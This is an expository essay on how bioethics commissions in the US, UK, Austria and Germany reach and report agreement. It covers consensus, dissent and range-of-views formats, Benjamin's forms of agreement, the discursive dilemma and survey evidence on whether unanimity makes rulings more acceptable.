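# Consensus and dissent in ethics commissions

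## What ethics commissions do and how they report

An ethics commission advises a government, a parliament or the public on contested moral questions, usually without power to decide them. Typical subjects are embryo research, assisted dying and genetic testing. The members meet over months or years, hear experts and interested groups, argue, and publish a report. The United States had a national commission by 1974, and many other countries followed from the late 1990s. According to the Austrian Bioethics Commission's *20 years of the Bioethics Commission* (2021), rapid advances in the life sciences were raising new questions about the beginning and end of life at that time.

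Governments turn to ethics commissions because citizens disagree, and the members of a carefully chosen commission disagree too. Some commissions work towards one recommendation that every member can sign. Others vote and publish the objections, and a few set out several positions and leave the choice to the reader.

In *Public Moral Discourse*, the philosopher Dan Brock (1995) identified four aims a commission may have. It may draft a law on a narrow question. It may look into unethical practices and propose remedies. It may try to change behaviour among hospitals, courts and doctors at the same time. Or it may aim only to influence public debate, either by sharpening a dispute or by forging agreement on it. Brock thought consensus building, broadly understood, was an important part of all four.

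Brock also stressed that commissions judge policies, which apply to many cases, and this affects how their members disagree. Someone may believe that a doctor acted rightly in ending a particular dying patient's life at her request, and still oppose a law permitting euthanasia for fear of abuse. Two members who disagree about that case can therefore vote the same way on the law. Costs, enforcement and political feasibility also matter, and Brock rejected the idea that ethicists should deal with "the ethics" and leave such matters to others. If you promise to meet a friend at three o'clock and then find that keeping the promise will cost you a lot of money, the moral question is whether to keep it at that cost. A split in a commission is therefore rarely just about principle. Members may differ over values, over facts or over how a law would work in practice, and readers cannot tell which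 from the recommendation alone.

### The main commissions

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research (1974–78) largely in response to well-publicised abuses of people in medical experiments. The commission recommended institutional review boards, committees that are meant to ensure research subjects are properly protected, and set out the moral principles behind its advice in the Belmont Report. The President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine and research (1980–83) proposed a uniform legal definition of death, and Brock reported that nearly all American states adopted it. An encyclopedia entry, *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*, describes the President's Commission as producing consensus reports that stated mainstream views, and credits its report on forgoing life-sustaining treatment with the development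 of living wills. People generally cite both commissions as successes, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Commissioned Papers* (1995).

President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics (2001–09) on a different plan, which the last part of this section describes. The council stopped operating on 30 September 2009, according to *Establishment of the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* (2010), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. President Obama replaced it with the commission named in that title, which his order limited to 13 experts (Federal Register, 2009). That commission lapsed around the end of his presidency in January 2017, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed a successor.

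The British government appointed the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1982–84), known as the Warnock Committee after its chair, the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members disagreed about embryo research and other issues. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which dates from 1991, is unusual among these bodies because a charitable foundation set it up. It has no duty to report to a minister and addresses its reports to any interested reader.

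The two German-speaking bodies are standing institutions. Austria's Bioethics Commission advises the Federal Chancellor and dates from 29 June 2001, according to the Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Bioethics Commission* page. The German Ethics Council, which operates under an act of parliament, held its first session on 11 April 2008. It replaced a National Ethics Council that the federal government had established in 2001.

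### Who sits on them, and what power they have

Politicians usually make the appointments. Bush's order, published in the Federal Register as *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), let the president name the chair and choose all the members, who could number up to 18 and could not be federal officials. The Austrian commission has 24 members on three-year terms, and the Chancellor picks the chair and two vice-chairs from among them, according to the Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Members of the Bioethics Commission*. In Germany, the federal government nominates half of the ethics council's 26 members and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the other half. The council had only 25 members in 2024 because the Bundestag had voted down the candidate of the far-right party AfD, according to the German Ethics Council (2024).

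The criteria for membership differ more than the procedures do. When members of the Austrian Parliament asked how the government would select its new commission, the Chancellery answered that it would choose people for their expertise in the relevant fields, from molecular biology to theology. The German council also has experts, but they are supposed to reflect the diversity of opinions in society as well. The encyclopedia entry *President's Council on Bioethics* reports that Leon Kass, the council's first chair, told its opening meeting that it was "a council on bioethics, not a council of bioethicists", and that its members came to the subject as thoughtful human beings. On the earlier American commissions, Brock noted, professional ethicists were typically a small minority. He did not think this changed the nature of the work, since ordinary people reason about right and wrong every day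 and need no laboratory training to do it, although ethicists have more practice in testing arguments.

These choices can strongly influence the outcome before a commission begins deliberating. A government that appoints like-minded people will easily get agreement under any procedure, so a unanimous report from such a commission is poor evidence that the question has an answer most people could accept.

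Ethics commissions can do little to enforce their conclusions. Bush's order expressly excluded approving projects and devising or overseeing regulations from the President's Council's role. The Austrian and German bodies issue opinions, which the Chancellor or the Bundestag may ignore. Brock, discussing the President's Commission, attributed a commission's influence to the prestige of a national body and the force of its reasoning, and gave more thought to the reasoning. He argued that a majority vote is a good way to decide whether to pay for a public park, but that it would be odd for a commission to announce that it had found, by 6 votes to 5, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. A vote does not make a policy just, and no body has final authority on moral questions. By the same reasoning, a vote of 11 to 0 would not settle the matter either, although it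 would seem much less odd.

The Austrian commission's account of its first twenty years gives some idea of how much influence a commission can have through persuasion. The Constitutional Court once asked it directly for an opinion on laws that limited fertility treatment to couples of different sexes, and the commission believes that some of the court's later findings reflected its work. But the first item on its list of wishes for the future was regular feedback from politicians on its opinions, presumably because it had not been getting much.

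### Three formats, one question

Suppose a minister asks a commission of twelve whether a clinic may use a dead man's stored sperm when his partner wants a child but he left no written consent. Eight members would allow it if a court finds good evidence that he wanted a child with her. Three would forbid it without his written consent. One would leave the decision to the partner.

A consensus report gives one recommendation in the name of all members. In this case the commission might advise that clinics be allowed to use the sperm, but only after a year's wait and once a court has found good evidence of the man's wishes. All twelve members sign, and the minister has a text she can hand to the lawyers. But she cannot tell from the recommendation alone that three members first wanted a ban, or whether those three were persuaded, accepted the year's wait as a fair compromise, or gave up after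 a long meeting.

Under the second format, the commission votes, and members who reject a recommendation may publish a formal dissent, a signed statement printed with the report. The court test now passes by nine votes to three. The three add a few pages arguing that nobody should become a father after his death on the basis of an inference. The minister learns that the ban has serious defenders and what their reasons are. She does not learn that one member of the majority would have left the decision entirely to the partner and voted for the court test as the closest available option.

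The last format is the range-of-views report, which deliberately sets out several positions and their arguments, with or without the number of members who hold each. The commission makes the best case it can for the ban, the court test and the partner's choice, and recommends none of them. This format gives the minister the most information about the disagreement but the least help in deciding. If the commission also leaves out the numbers, she cannot tell whether half the members support the partner's choice or only one does.

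Reports often mix these formats. A commission may agree on nine recommendations and divide on the tenth, or describe a range of views and then say which most members prefer. Under the German Ethics Council's rules of procedure (2025), for example, when an opinion contains rival positions, the council normally prints the names of the members who chose each position beneath it.

### A unanimity rule and a consensus aim

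"Working by consensus" can mean two different arrangements. Under a unanimity rule, a body adopts nothing unless every member agrees. Under a consensus aim, a body is instructed or accustomed to seek the widest agreement, but it has another way to finish if that fails.

A single objector has more power under a unanimity rule than under a consensus aim. In the earlier example of the dead man's sperm, a unanimity rule lets any one of the three opponents block the report, so the other members must persuade them, offer concessions or give up on the report. Under a consensus aim, the nine can negotiate for as long as they think it worthwhile and then vote. An objector who holds out prevents unanimity, which may embarrass everyone, but the report still appears. Members may feel pressure to agree in both cases, though not necessarily to the same degree.

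The Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Order of the Federal Chancellor Regarding the Establishment of a Bioethics Commission* (2001, as amended up to 2012) requires the commission to try for agreement, but lets it decide by a majority of the votes cast if that fails. Members may not abstain, and the chair has a casting vote. The commission seems to have rarely needed the majority rule, since it says it passed the vast majority of its opinions unanimously. A record of unanimous reports therefore does not prove that a commission has a unanimity rule.

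In its English account of this procedure, the commission writes that majority voting without abstentions assures the Chancellor of "a unanimous opinion", which a majority vote cannot do. The German original, from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, makes better sense because it has *einheitliche Meinung*, a single opinion. The commission meant that its voting rule always produces one answer, whether or not every member agrees with it.

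### Two instructions from 2001

The Austrian commission and the President's Council were founded within five months of each other, but their founders gave them nearly opposite instructions. At the time, governments in Europe and North America were arguing about embryonic stem cell research.

The Austrian order requires the commission to strive for the "greatest possible degree of consensus" in its decisions. The American Executive Order 13237, which Bush signed on 28 November 2001, gives the Council a different aim. Section 2(c) directs it to give a full account of the "complex and often competing moral positions" on an issue, and not to let "an overriding concern to find consensus" guide its work. The Council may therefore offer a variety of views on a question instead of seeking a single position. Kass read from this passage at the first meeting, in January 2002, and added that he thought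 complete agreement was unlikely anyway.

The two texts are closer than they look. Bush's order let the Council seek consensus as long as this was not its overriding concern, and it permitted but did not require the Council to publish several views. The order contains no voting rule. The Austrian commission is instructed to seek agreement, but it must also formulate any differences of opinion specifically and publish them, so its rules on disclosing disagreement are stricter than the Council's.

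That duty covers only the disagreement left at the end, however. A member who drops an objection earlier, for good reasons or bad, has nothing to publish. The contrast between the two orders therefore raises the question of how the search for consensus affects moral disagreement before anyone votes, but neither text contains the answer. The search may push members to examine their differences until they find something they can all defend, but it may also lead the minority to see objecting as bad manners. The American instruction has a risk too, since members who need not agree may stop arguing too early and give the minister a dispute that another month's work would have narrowed.

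## What it means for a commission to agree

People use the word "consensus" loosely, so anyone studying what the search for consensus does to moral disagreement first has to define it. In *The Value of Consensus*, the philosopher Martin Benjamin (1995) began with 33 doctors, bioethicists and medical economists who met in Appleton, Wisconsin, in 1988 to write guidelines on stopping medical treatment. They published the guidelines as "The Appleton Consensus", although a minority had dissented on two points of detail. In *In Favour of Medical Dissensus*, Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu (2015) quoted several guidelines that tell doctors to seek consensus before they limit a patient's treatment. None of these guidelines defined the term, and the dictionary definitions ranged from unanimity to the view of most of those concerned.

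### Benjamin's four forms of agreement

Benjamin described a scale of ways a commission can agree, from full agreement to a vote.

In a complete consensus, members agree on both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Benjamin did not expect many commissions to start out this way, because their subjects are disputed and their membership is mixed. Complete consensus is more likely at the end of the work, especially when a question is so new that nobody arrives with a firm view. Jonathan Moreno, in the encyclopedia entry *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, likewise thought that members who truly seek consensus start out puzzled and look for an answer together.

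Members reach an overlapping consensus when they agree on a recommendation for different reasons. Benjamin took the term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for agreement on basic principles of justice among people with different religions and philosophies. In the earlier example of the court test for using a dead man's stored sperm, one member supports the test because a man should decide what happens to his own sperm, and another because a child should be able to learn that their father wanted them. Both members think the test is right, and neither has given anything up.

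In a compromise, members jointly support a position that differs from what each thinks is right. Benjamin described compromise as mutual concession for mutual gain, and he interpreted the Warnock Committee's 14-day limit on embryo research as an example. The members keep their original views and may later try to persuade the others, but for now they prefer one recommendation to a deadlock. Moreno (2002), in *Making Sense of Consensus*, also regarded compromise as a way of carrying on without resolving the problem. He pointed to slavery in the United States as a crisis that no compromise could manage indefinitely.

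The last form on Benjamin's list is a vote whose result all members agreed beforehand to accept. Suppose the commission cannot find a compromise between two recommendations, but every member thinks either would be better than none. They can then agree to vote and adopt whichever wins. Benjamin saw this as partly consensus, since everyone accepts the procedure, and partly compromise, since everyone accepts the risk of losing. But if some members never consented to the vote, he thought it unfair to attribute the result to the whole commission rather than only to those who voted for it.

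Benjamin's condition is stricter than it sounds. A member who believes that embryo research kills people is unlikely to think a report permitting it is better than no report, so she has no reason to agree to the vote. When the Austrian Bioethics Commission decides by majority, its members meet the condition only if accepting a seat counts as consenting to the commission's rules. It probably does, but a member who accepted a general rule when she joined has consented to less than one who agrees to a vote on the question at hand.

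### Acquiescence, and what a signature can hide

Members can also sign without agreeing in any of these ways. A member acquiesces when she signs or stays silent while still disagreeing, without having been offered a concession. She may do so because the chair wants to finish, because she is tired of being the awkward one, or because she is deferring to experts. She may also think the point is too small to fight over, which is usually harmless. In an encyclopedia entry, Moreno warns against acquiescing to expertise for its own sake, since experts can agree on a moral question and still be wrong. It is sensible for a lay member to take a geneticist's word on how embryos develop, but she is acquiescing if she still disagrees with him about how much embryos matter and signs because he is a geneticist.

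It can be hard to tell acquiescence from compromise. Dryzek and Niemeyer's *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006) notes that the parties to a mediated dispute often accept an outcome only because they fear the alternative. Environmental groups may sign up to "responsible development", for example, because they expect irresponsible development otherwise. Their agreement is a compromise if the developers gave something up to get it, but closer to acquiescence if the groups simply saw that they were going to lose.

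Suppose that a member who first wanted to ban the use of the dead man's sperm signs a report recommending the court test and a year's wait. She could be thinking any of the following:

| Form of agreement | What she thinks when she signs |
|---|---|
| Complete consensus | The court test is right, for the same reasons the others have. |
| Overlapping consensus | The court test is right, for reasons of my own. |
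| Compromise | A ban would be right, but the year's wait goes some way to meet my objection. |
| Vote agreed beforehand | A ban would be right, but I promised to accept the result. |
| Acquiescence | A ban would be right, but I have stopped arguing. |

The printed recommendation and her signature are the same in all five cases. Printing the reasons as well is of limited help, because a member can let through a paragraph she does not believe as easily as a recommendation. A commission can state that it reached a compromise or took a vote, but acquiescence is harder to disclose because those who know about it chose to keep quiet. It may come to light only in minutes, early drafts or later interviews.

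### Eleven members who could not agree why

Benjamin's example of an overlapping consensus was the American National Commission on research with human subjects. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with the commission for several years, writes in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that five of its eleven members were scientists and the other six were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Many onlookers expected a confusion of rival opinions, and one supposed that the commission would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five.

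The members never split along the line between scientists and non-scientists. In almost every case they came close to agreement even on detailed recommendations, such as what consent researchers need for medical studies on five-year-old children. Toulmin thought this was because they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer and easier ones. When they were not unanimous, they always knew what they disagreed about. But when they asked which principles justified their conclusions, "they could not agree why they agreed about it", in Toulmin's words. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

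Toulmin inferred that the principles had contributed little to the members' judgements. The members were surer of their judgement about the five-year-olds than of any principle behind it. He came to suspect that people cite principles mainly to connect a moral judgement with their other beliefs, and that we therefore learn more about Catholicism than about ethics from Catholic principles.

That is a lot to conclude from eleven people. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had similarly observed that ethicists often agree on practical issues while disagreeing on fundamentals. Dryzek and Niemeyer objected that he was mainly talking about ethicists in Western societies, most of whom are liberals of some kind, and that much deeper divisions exist in the world. The commissioners may likewise have had more in common than their labels suggest. Toulmin was also recalling his own experience in a lecture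 against the overuse of rules and principles. His account is still good evidence for the modest claim Benjamin needed, that people can agree on detailed recommendations without agreeing on the principles behind them.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a similar pattern in the law. He argued that participants in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges with different theories of why free speech matters can still agree that a city may not ban a particular march. The court can then settle the case without deciding who is right about the foundations of morality. Sunstein saw this as a source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect.

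Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement is less demanding than Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which all the parties must have moral reasons for what they accept. On Dryzek and Niemeyer's reading, Sunstein lets the parties consent for completely different reasons, moral or not. They thought Rawls would object that such agreements are insecure, and that professional mediators would answer from experience that they last. Moreno's encyclopedia entry is closer to the mediators' view. Moreno wrote that superficial agreement is often quite adequate, and that trying for deeper agreement may backfire if the attempt fails and damages the group's solidarity.

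### When the missing reasons matter

A minister can manage without a commission's reasons until a case comes up that its recommendation doesn't cover. Suppose a clinic holds the sperm of a man who told his friends he hoped it would go to an infertile couple after his death. The commission's advice was only about partners. The member who thinks a man should decide what happens to his own sperm would allow the donation. The member who thinks a child should be able to learn that its father wanted it might well object, because the man wanted to help a couple and never planned to have this child. These two members agreed entirely about the partner, but the minister can't use their agreement to decide the new case.

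If the commission had reached and published a complete consensus, an official could apply the shared reason to the donation. A compromise would give him less to go on than an overlapping consensus. The members arrived at the year's wait by bargaining, and nobody claimed that a year was right and six months wrong, so he has no principle to extend to the donation.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a related point about religious toleration, which Dryzek and Niemeyer used against Rawls. Some Christians support toleration because they believe each person is responsible to God for his own beliefs, Kantians because they value autonomy, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they value individuality and the free exchange of ideas. Waldron thought that these groups were supporting different kinds of toleration, and that the differences would appear in the disputes that people need the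 principle to resolve.

### The discursive dilemma

A commission cannot reliably avoid this problem by voting on its reasons and printing those that win, because the winning reasons may not support the winning recommendation, even when every member's own position is consistent. Philosophers call this mismatch the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a three-member commission is considering embryo research. All three agree that the law should permit the research if and only if two premises are true: early embryos are not persons (P), and scientists cannot get the benefit in any other way (Q).

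| | P: embryos are not persons | Q: no other way to get the benefit | Permit the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A thinks that embryos are not persons and that adult cells cannot replace them in the research, so A would permit it. B agrees that embryos are not persons but thinks that scientists could use adult cells instead. C agrees that adult cells cannot replace embryos but regards embryos as persons. The commission will recommend permitting the research if it votes on each premise and then draws the conclusion, but it will recommend a ban if it votes directly on the research.

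A consensus report could recommend the ban with all three members' signatures, but the drafter would have trouble explaining it. The only arguments for a ban are that embryos are persons and that adult cells would suffice, and a majority of the commission rejects each one. The easiest solution would be to give few reasons or none. The minister would then not learn that A had either acquiesced or accepted a concession, such as a promise to review the ban in five years.

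If the commission votes on the ban and allows formal dissents, B and C form the majority and A dissents. A can write a clear argument, but B and C can't write one together because each rejects the other's reason, so they must either publish two separate opinions or settle for something vague. If the commission voted on the premises instead, it would recommend permitting the research, with two of its three members dissenting.

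A range-of-views report would set out three positions, each internally consistent, and the minister would learn that B's objection depends on a claim about laboratory methods. If later experiments show that adult cells are inadequate, B will change sides and a majority will favour the research; if adult cells prove to work just as well, A will change sides and all three will oppose it. C will oppose it whatever the experiments show. The minister would not learn from a bare recommendation against embryo research, even a unanimous one, that new evidence could reverse it.

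### The organ-sharing committee

The National Commission agreed about particular cases but not about principles. The opposite can also happen. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, noted that people who disagree about a great deal can still agree on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, and that such agreements are crucial to making constitutions. The ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which manages organ allocation in the United States, reached this kind of agreement in a statement published in 1992. Benjamin, a member of the committee, described its work.

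The committee identified three principles for allocating organs. Utility meant the net medical benefit, justice meant fair treatment of everyone waiting for an organ, and autonomy meant respect for patients' informed choices. The members then had to decide what to do when these conflict. They rejected a fixed ranking because any ranking would have unacceptable results in some situations. They also rejected deciding case by case on intuition, because intuitions differ so much that this would lead to deadlock or to different treatment between transplant centres. They gave utility and justice equal status, so no allocation policy may pursue the greatest medical benefit without any regard for fairness, or fairness at the expense of the overall benefit.

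The members still disagreed about which principle should come first, and they said so in the statement. They called their formula both a consensus for purposes of policy and "a fair and workable compromise". They explained that they had compromised because neither side had conclusive arguments, both had plausible ones, and people in a pluralistic society hold every view from pure utilitarianism to extreme egalitarianism. In Benjamin's terms, the members compromised on how to rank the principles but reached something like complete consensus on why a compromise was needed, which readers can see only because the committee chose to print it.

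The formula did not settle every case. One question was whether patients whose livers had failed because of alcohol should compete equally with other patients for the limited supply of livers, provided they had stopped drinking and passed careful screening. The subcommittee that drafted the statement discussed this at length and took a straw vote, which came out 3–2. Its members concluded that they could not in good conscience answer the question as a group. In the final statement, the committee reported that it had not reached a single position on whether to take organ-damaging behaviour into account, even without any intention to punish, and gave the arguments for and against.

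The subcommittee could have adopted the majority's answer after the three-to-two straw vote, but a straw vote only tests opinion, and nobody had promised to accept the result. Giving utility and justice equal status did not help much either, probably because the members disagreed about what justice requires when patients have contributed to their own illness. Someone can accept that fairness matters as much as medical benefit and still not know whether it is fair to put a former drinker further down the list.

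Benjamin compared this with a hospital ethics committee that the philosopher Ruth Macklin had written about. That committee tried for two years to decide whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. It finally gave up on a policy, described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her doctor.

### Agreement on which positions are legitimate

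Even on the liver question, the organ-sharing committee agreed that both sides had arguments worth printing. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this "meta-consensus", meaning agreement on which positions are legitimate, whether or not people agree on which is right. People may accept that each other's values deserve weight but rank them differently, find each other's factual beliefs credible without sharing them, or agree on what the real options are. For example, a citizens' jury of twelve considered five options for a road through a rainforest in northern Australia. The jurors came to agree that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it open in some form, and in the end seven wanted to close it.

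Their harder example was a dialogue on AIDS policy in Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met under a mediator to advise the state government. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral one. Neither side converted the other, but both eventually signed a statement that prevention methods had to suit communities with different moral views. They then agreed on specific measures, including moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked. Afterwards, when a discussion of whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to become a heated argument, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

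Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, later proposed meta-consensus as an ideal outcome of deliberation. It is easier to reach than agreement on values, but it may not settle the decision. The three members in the embryo example already agree that P and Q are the questions that matter. Even if they also accepted each other's answers as reasonable, they would still have a majority for each premise and a majority against the research.

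A meta-consensus also leaves some people out. Dryzek and Niemeyer did not want it to cover Nazi values or crackpot science, and they warned that interested parties can manipulate its limits, as when oil companies pay for studies that cast doubt on climate change. A commission that publishes several positions and recommends none therefore still has to agree on which to print. Members who lose a vote can publish a dissent, but readers of a range-of-views report may never learn about a position the commission left out.

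## The case for a single agreed recommendation

A minister may be more inclined to follow a unanimous report, and may also have better reason to. Defenders of consensus reports argue that a united commission is more persuasive, that agreement reached in the right way has moral weight, and that agreement among many careful people is evidence that they are right.

### A body that can only persuade

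In 1984, Morris Abram, the lawyer who chaired the President's Commission, and the attorney Susan Wolf defended its practice of seeking near-unanimity. Benjamin quotes their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A commission has no coercive power, so it can affect policy only by persuading people.
2. A commission that disagrees internally cannot persuade, because its members are then only voicing possible arguments.
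3. A commission must therefore come as close to unanimity as it can if it is to have any effect at all.

Abram and Wolf contrasted this with courts and legislatures, which can act on a bare majority. They added that the law had required their commission to include people with different backgrounds and ethical views, which made agreement harder to reach but more impressive.

The first premise, that a commission can only persuade, is nearly true. The President's Commission had slightly more power, because a federal agency that received one of its recommendations had to publish it and then, within 180 days, either accept it or explain why not. But the commission could not enforce this duty unless Congress took an interest.

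The commission's report on forgoing life-sustaining treatment illustrates the second premise. At the start, some commissioners believed it was always illegal and immoral for doctors to withdraw such treatment. But all the commissioners agreed that patients should be able to refuse care that would not give them an outcome they valued. Those who had opposed withdrawal changed their minds as they reasoned from that shared view, and the report became the commission's most influential with courts and policymakers. Agreement did not always make a report influential. The commission's report on compensating people injured in medical research restated what experts in the field already thought, and decades later the federal research agencies had still not acted.

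### Do people accept unanimous decisions more readily?

Judges share Abram and Wolf's belief. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone 2014) reports that Chief Justice Earl Warren feared a split decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on racial segregation in public schools, would feed resistance to the ruling. The justices were deeply divided at first, and Warren negotiated a unanimous opinion. To test whether such efforts are worthwhile, political scientists have since described a ruling to people and varied the vote they reported.

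Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?*, asked Americans about an imaginary sequel to the disputed presidential election of 2000, in which the authorities had to decide what to do with Florida's ballots. Some people read that the judges had been almost unanimous, and others that they had split along party lines. This difference had little effect on whether people accepted the decision. But opinions about that election were so fixed that perhaps nothing about how the judges voted could have changed them.

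Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) studied court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, and found that unanimity increased support for the rulings on all three. The participants, all political science undergraduates at one Californian university, read mock newspaper articles that varied in whether the court was unanimous and whether it had followed precedent.

Salamone surveyed 600 people across the United States and told them that the Supreme Court had ruled 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4, or told them nothing about the vote. On same-sex unions, the vote had no detectable effect. On a dry question about contract disputes, large majorities helped. Among people who had opposed the ruling beforehand, about 46% accepted it whether the vote was 9–0 or 8–1, compared with 29% of those who heard nothing about the vote. But on whether employers may read messages on company phones, 46% of opponents accepted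 a 5–4 ruling and 32% accepted one with no vote mentioned. Salamone suggested that the losing side likes to see that someone argued its case. However, each of these groups had only 57 to 73 people, and a simple comparison between them could not rule out chance.

The largest of these tests comes from Norway. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) used a representative panel of 1,085 people and three invented Supreme Court rulings. One was about whether the children of illegal immigrants could stay if the state deported their parents, one about employers reading messages on work phones, and one about whether quarrelling neighbours must try mediation before going to court. Participants read that the judges had been unanimous, that they had split three to two, or nothing about the vote, and then rated how acceptable the ruling was. Unanimity raised acceptance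 of the asylum and neighbour rulings by about 5 percentage points each, but neither effect was statistically significant. The three-to-two split raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by 9 points, a significant effect. It raised acceptance of the other two by about 4 points, which was not significant.

Bentsen concluded that dissent can increase support for a ruling on a prominent issue because it shows people that the process was fair. This is plausible, but his survey did not ask people whether they thought the process was fair. He compared each version of a ruling with the one that left out the vote. The difference between the split and unanimous versions of the asylum ruling was small relative to the margin of error, so his results don't show that people prefer a split court to a united one. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, and that result may also be due to chance.

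People's existing views affected their acceptance of the ruling far more than the vote did. In the group that heard nothing about the vote, people who already opposed the asylum ruling were 53 points less likely to accept it than people who favoured it. Among opponents, those who respected the court most were almost 50 points more likely to accept the ruling than those who respected it least. If commissions work in the same way, a good reputation will help them more than a few extra signatures.

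The experiments therefore give the second premise weak support at best, though they don't test it directly. The participants were members of the public judging court rulings that would take effect anyway, whereas Abram and Wolf were worried about advice that a government is free to ignore. *The dilemma of dissent*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, extends the worry from courts to expert committees of all kinds, arguing that they will find it harder to convince outsiders they are right if they cannot agree among themselves. That may well be true when the outsider is a minister who wants a reason not to act.

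People also normally learn about a split from newspapers and from the losing side, which a sentence in a survey imitates poorly. In the decade from 1994, American newspapers wrote only about a fifth as many hostile editorials about an 8–1 Supreme Court ruling as about a comparable 5–4 ruling. The experiments leave out this effect, so they may underestimate the value of a large majority. More recently, *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) draws on three experiments based on actual Supreme Court rulings, and its title suggests scepticism about the value of unanimity.

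### What a commission may give up to agree

Even if unanimity persuades, reaching it may weaken the recommendation. According to Benjamin, the staff of the President's Commission wanted its 1983 report on access to health care to say that people have a right to health care. Most of the commissioners and the executive director did not, and the two sides settled on saying that society has an obligation to provide access to it.

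Ronald Bayer, who studied the commission's deliberations, thought it a serious loss that the commission spoke of an obligation of society rather than of rights. In recent American history, people with little power had made their claims in the language of rights. An obligation of society, he argued, leaves them waiting for the powerful to recognise it. Baruch Brody had a different complaint. He thought Americans had no coherent policy on access to health care because they disagreed about distributive justice, and that the commission should have set out several theories of justice, explained what each implied and asked society to choose.

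A defender of consensus can reply that a report proclaiming a right to health care would have drawn several dissents and might have achieved even less. A consensus report can also describe the opposing views in full before giving its agreed conclusion, so commissioners need not choose between explaining a dispute and recommending something. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who sat on the President's Council, disagreed about the value of consensus. The defender's reply works well for life-sustaining treatment, where the commissioners changed their minds. It works less well for health care, where each side apparently kept its view and the commission found a phrase that both could sign. Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice who would soon return as Chief Justice, made a similar distinction about courts in 1928 (quoted by Salamone). He thought that unanimity strongly commends a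 decision to the public if judges reach it "without sacrifice of conviction", but that merely formal unanimity is undesirable whatever the public thinks of it.

### When agreement carries moral weight

Abram and Wolf's argument applies equally to a bad recommendation, since a united commission could persuade people to accept that too. Benjamin therefore asked whether agreement can also give people a moral reason to accept a commission's recommendation.

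His first premise was that reasonable people will continue to disagree about many moral questions. By "reasonable" he meant more than rational. A doctor who lies to a patient to get her consent to a beneficial treatment may be acting rationally, since the lie serves his aim of making her well, but he is not being reasonable, because he considers her aims only as obstacles to his. The second premise was that some questions still need one answer for everyone. For example, a country cannot run a national organ-sharing system on several sets of rules at once. The third was that respect for people who disagree requires an informed agreement, reached without force or deception.

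A government cannot get every citizen's agreement, but Benjamin thought that a commission's agreement has moral weight if it meets certain conditions:

- The members have, or can call on, all the relevant expertise, and they pay particular attention to the viewpoints of patients and citizens.
- They try to identify every reasonable position and consider each one fairly.
- No member or faction dominates the gathering of information, the discussion or the decision.
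- The members reach an informed and uncoerced agreement on what each of them regards as the best answer for public purposes.

Any of the forms of agreement that Benjamin distinguished is enough, including a compromise or a vote that everyone accepted beforehand. The recommendation then deserves a presumption in its favour, and people who reject it have to show why it is flawed as a policy for a society whose members disagree. In his view, the Appleton group, which wrote the guidelines on stopping treatment, fell short of the first condition because it consisted only of doctors, bioethicists and economists.

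He also proposed testing the recommendation itself by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it as a basis for public policy, a test he adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He thought people can reasonably reject a policy that ignores their moral position, but not a coherent policy that acknowledges the disagreement, includes important elements of their own position, and respects as many reasonable positions as any workable alternative would.

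The obvious objection is that people can agree and still be wrong, a point for which Benjamin cites Moreno. Moreno later wrote of a "moral paradox of consensus". The apparent paradox is that governments keep appointing commissions and treating their agreement as if it mattered morally, though nobody thinks that twelve people can make a policy right by agreeing to it. Benjamin answered that the moral weight of an agreement comes from how the members reached it and what it contains. The agreement creates only a presumption, and readers should still examine the reasoning before they accept the conclusion.

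This answer meets the objection, but it makes unanimity less important. If fair procedure and broad appeal give a recommendation its weight, one that passes nine to three after a fair hearing should have much of that weight too. Benjamin himself judged the Warnock Committee's 14-day limit on embryo research difficult for anyone to reasonably reject, although some members of the committee rejected it and published a minority report.

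Benjamin could say that these members were entitled as individuals to think the research wrong, but had no reasonable ground as citizens for rejecting the limit as public policy. This is hard to accept of someone who believes the research kills people. The policy is supposed to include important elements of her position, but a rule that forbids killing only after the fourteenth day includes little of it.

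Other critics doubted that agreement among commissioners is much evidence of what the rest of society could accept. In *Moral Consensus in Bioethics* (2002), Trotter described a dispute between bioethicists who wanted to build consensus on public policy and more libertarian ones, including himself, who wanted moral communities to be free to go their own way. H. Tristram Engelhardt, on the libertarian side, thought that citizens from different communities could be "moral strangers" to each other. Trotter thought these citizens shared important values, but not enough for a robust consensus on contentious questions.

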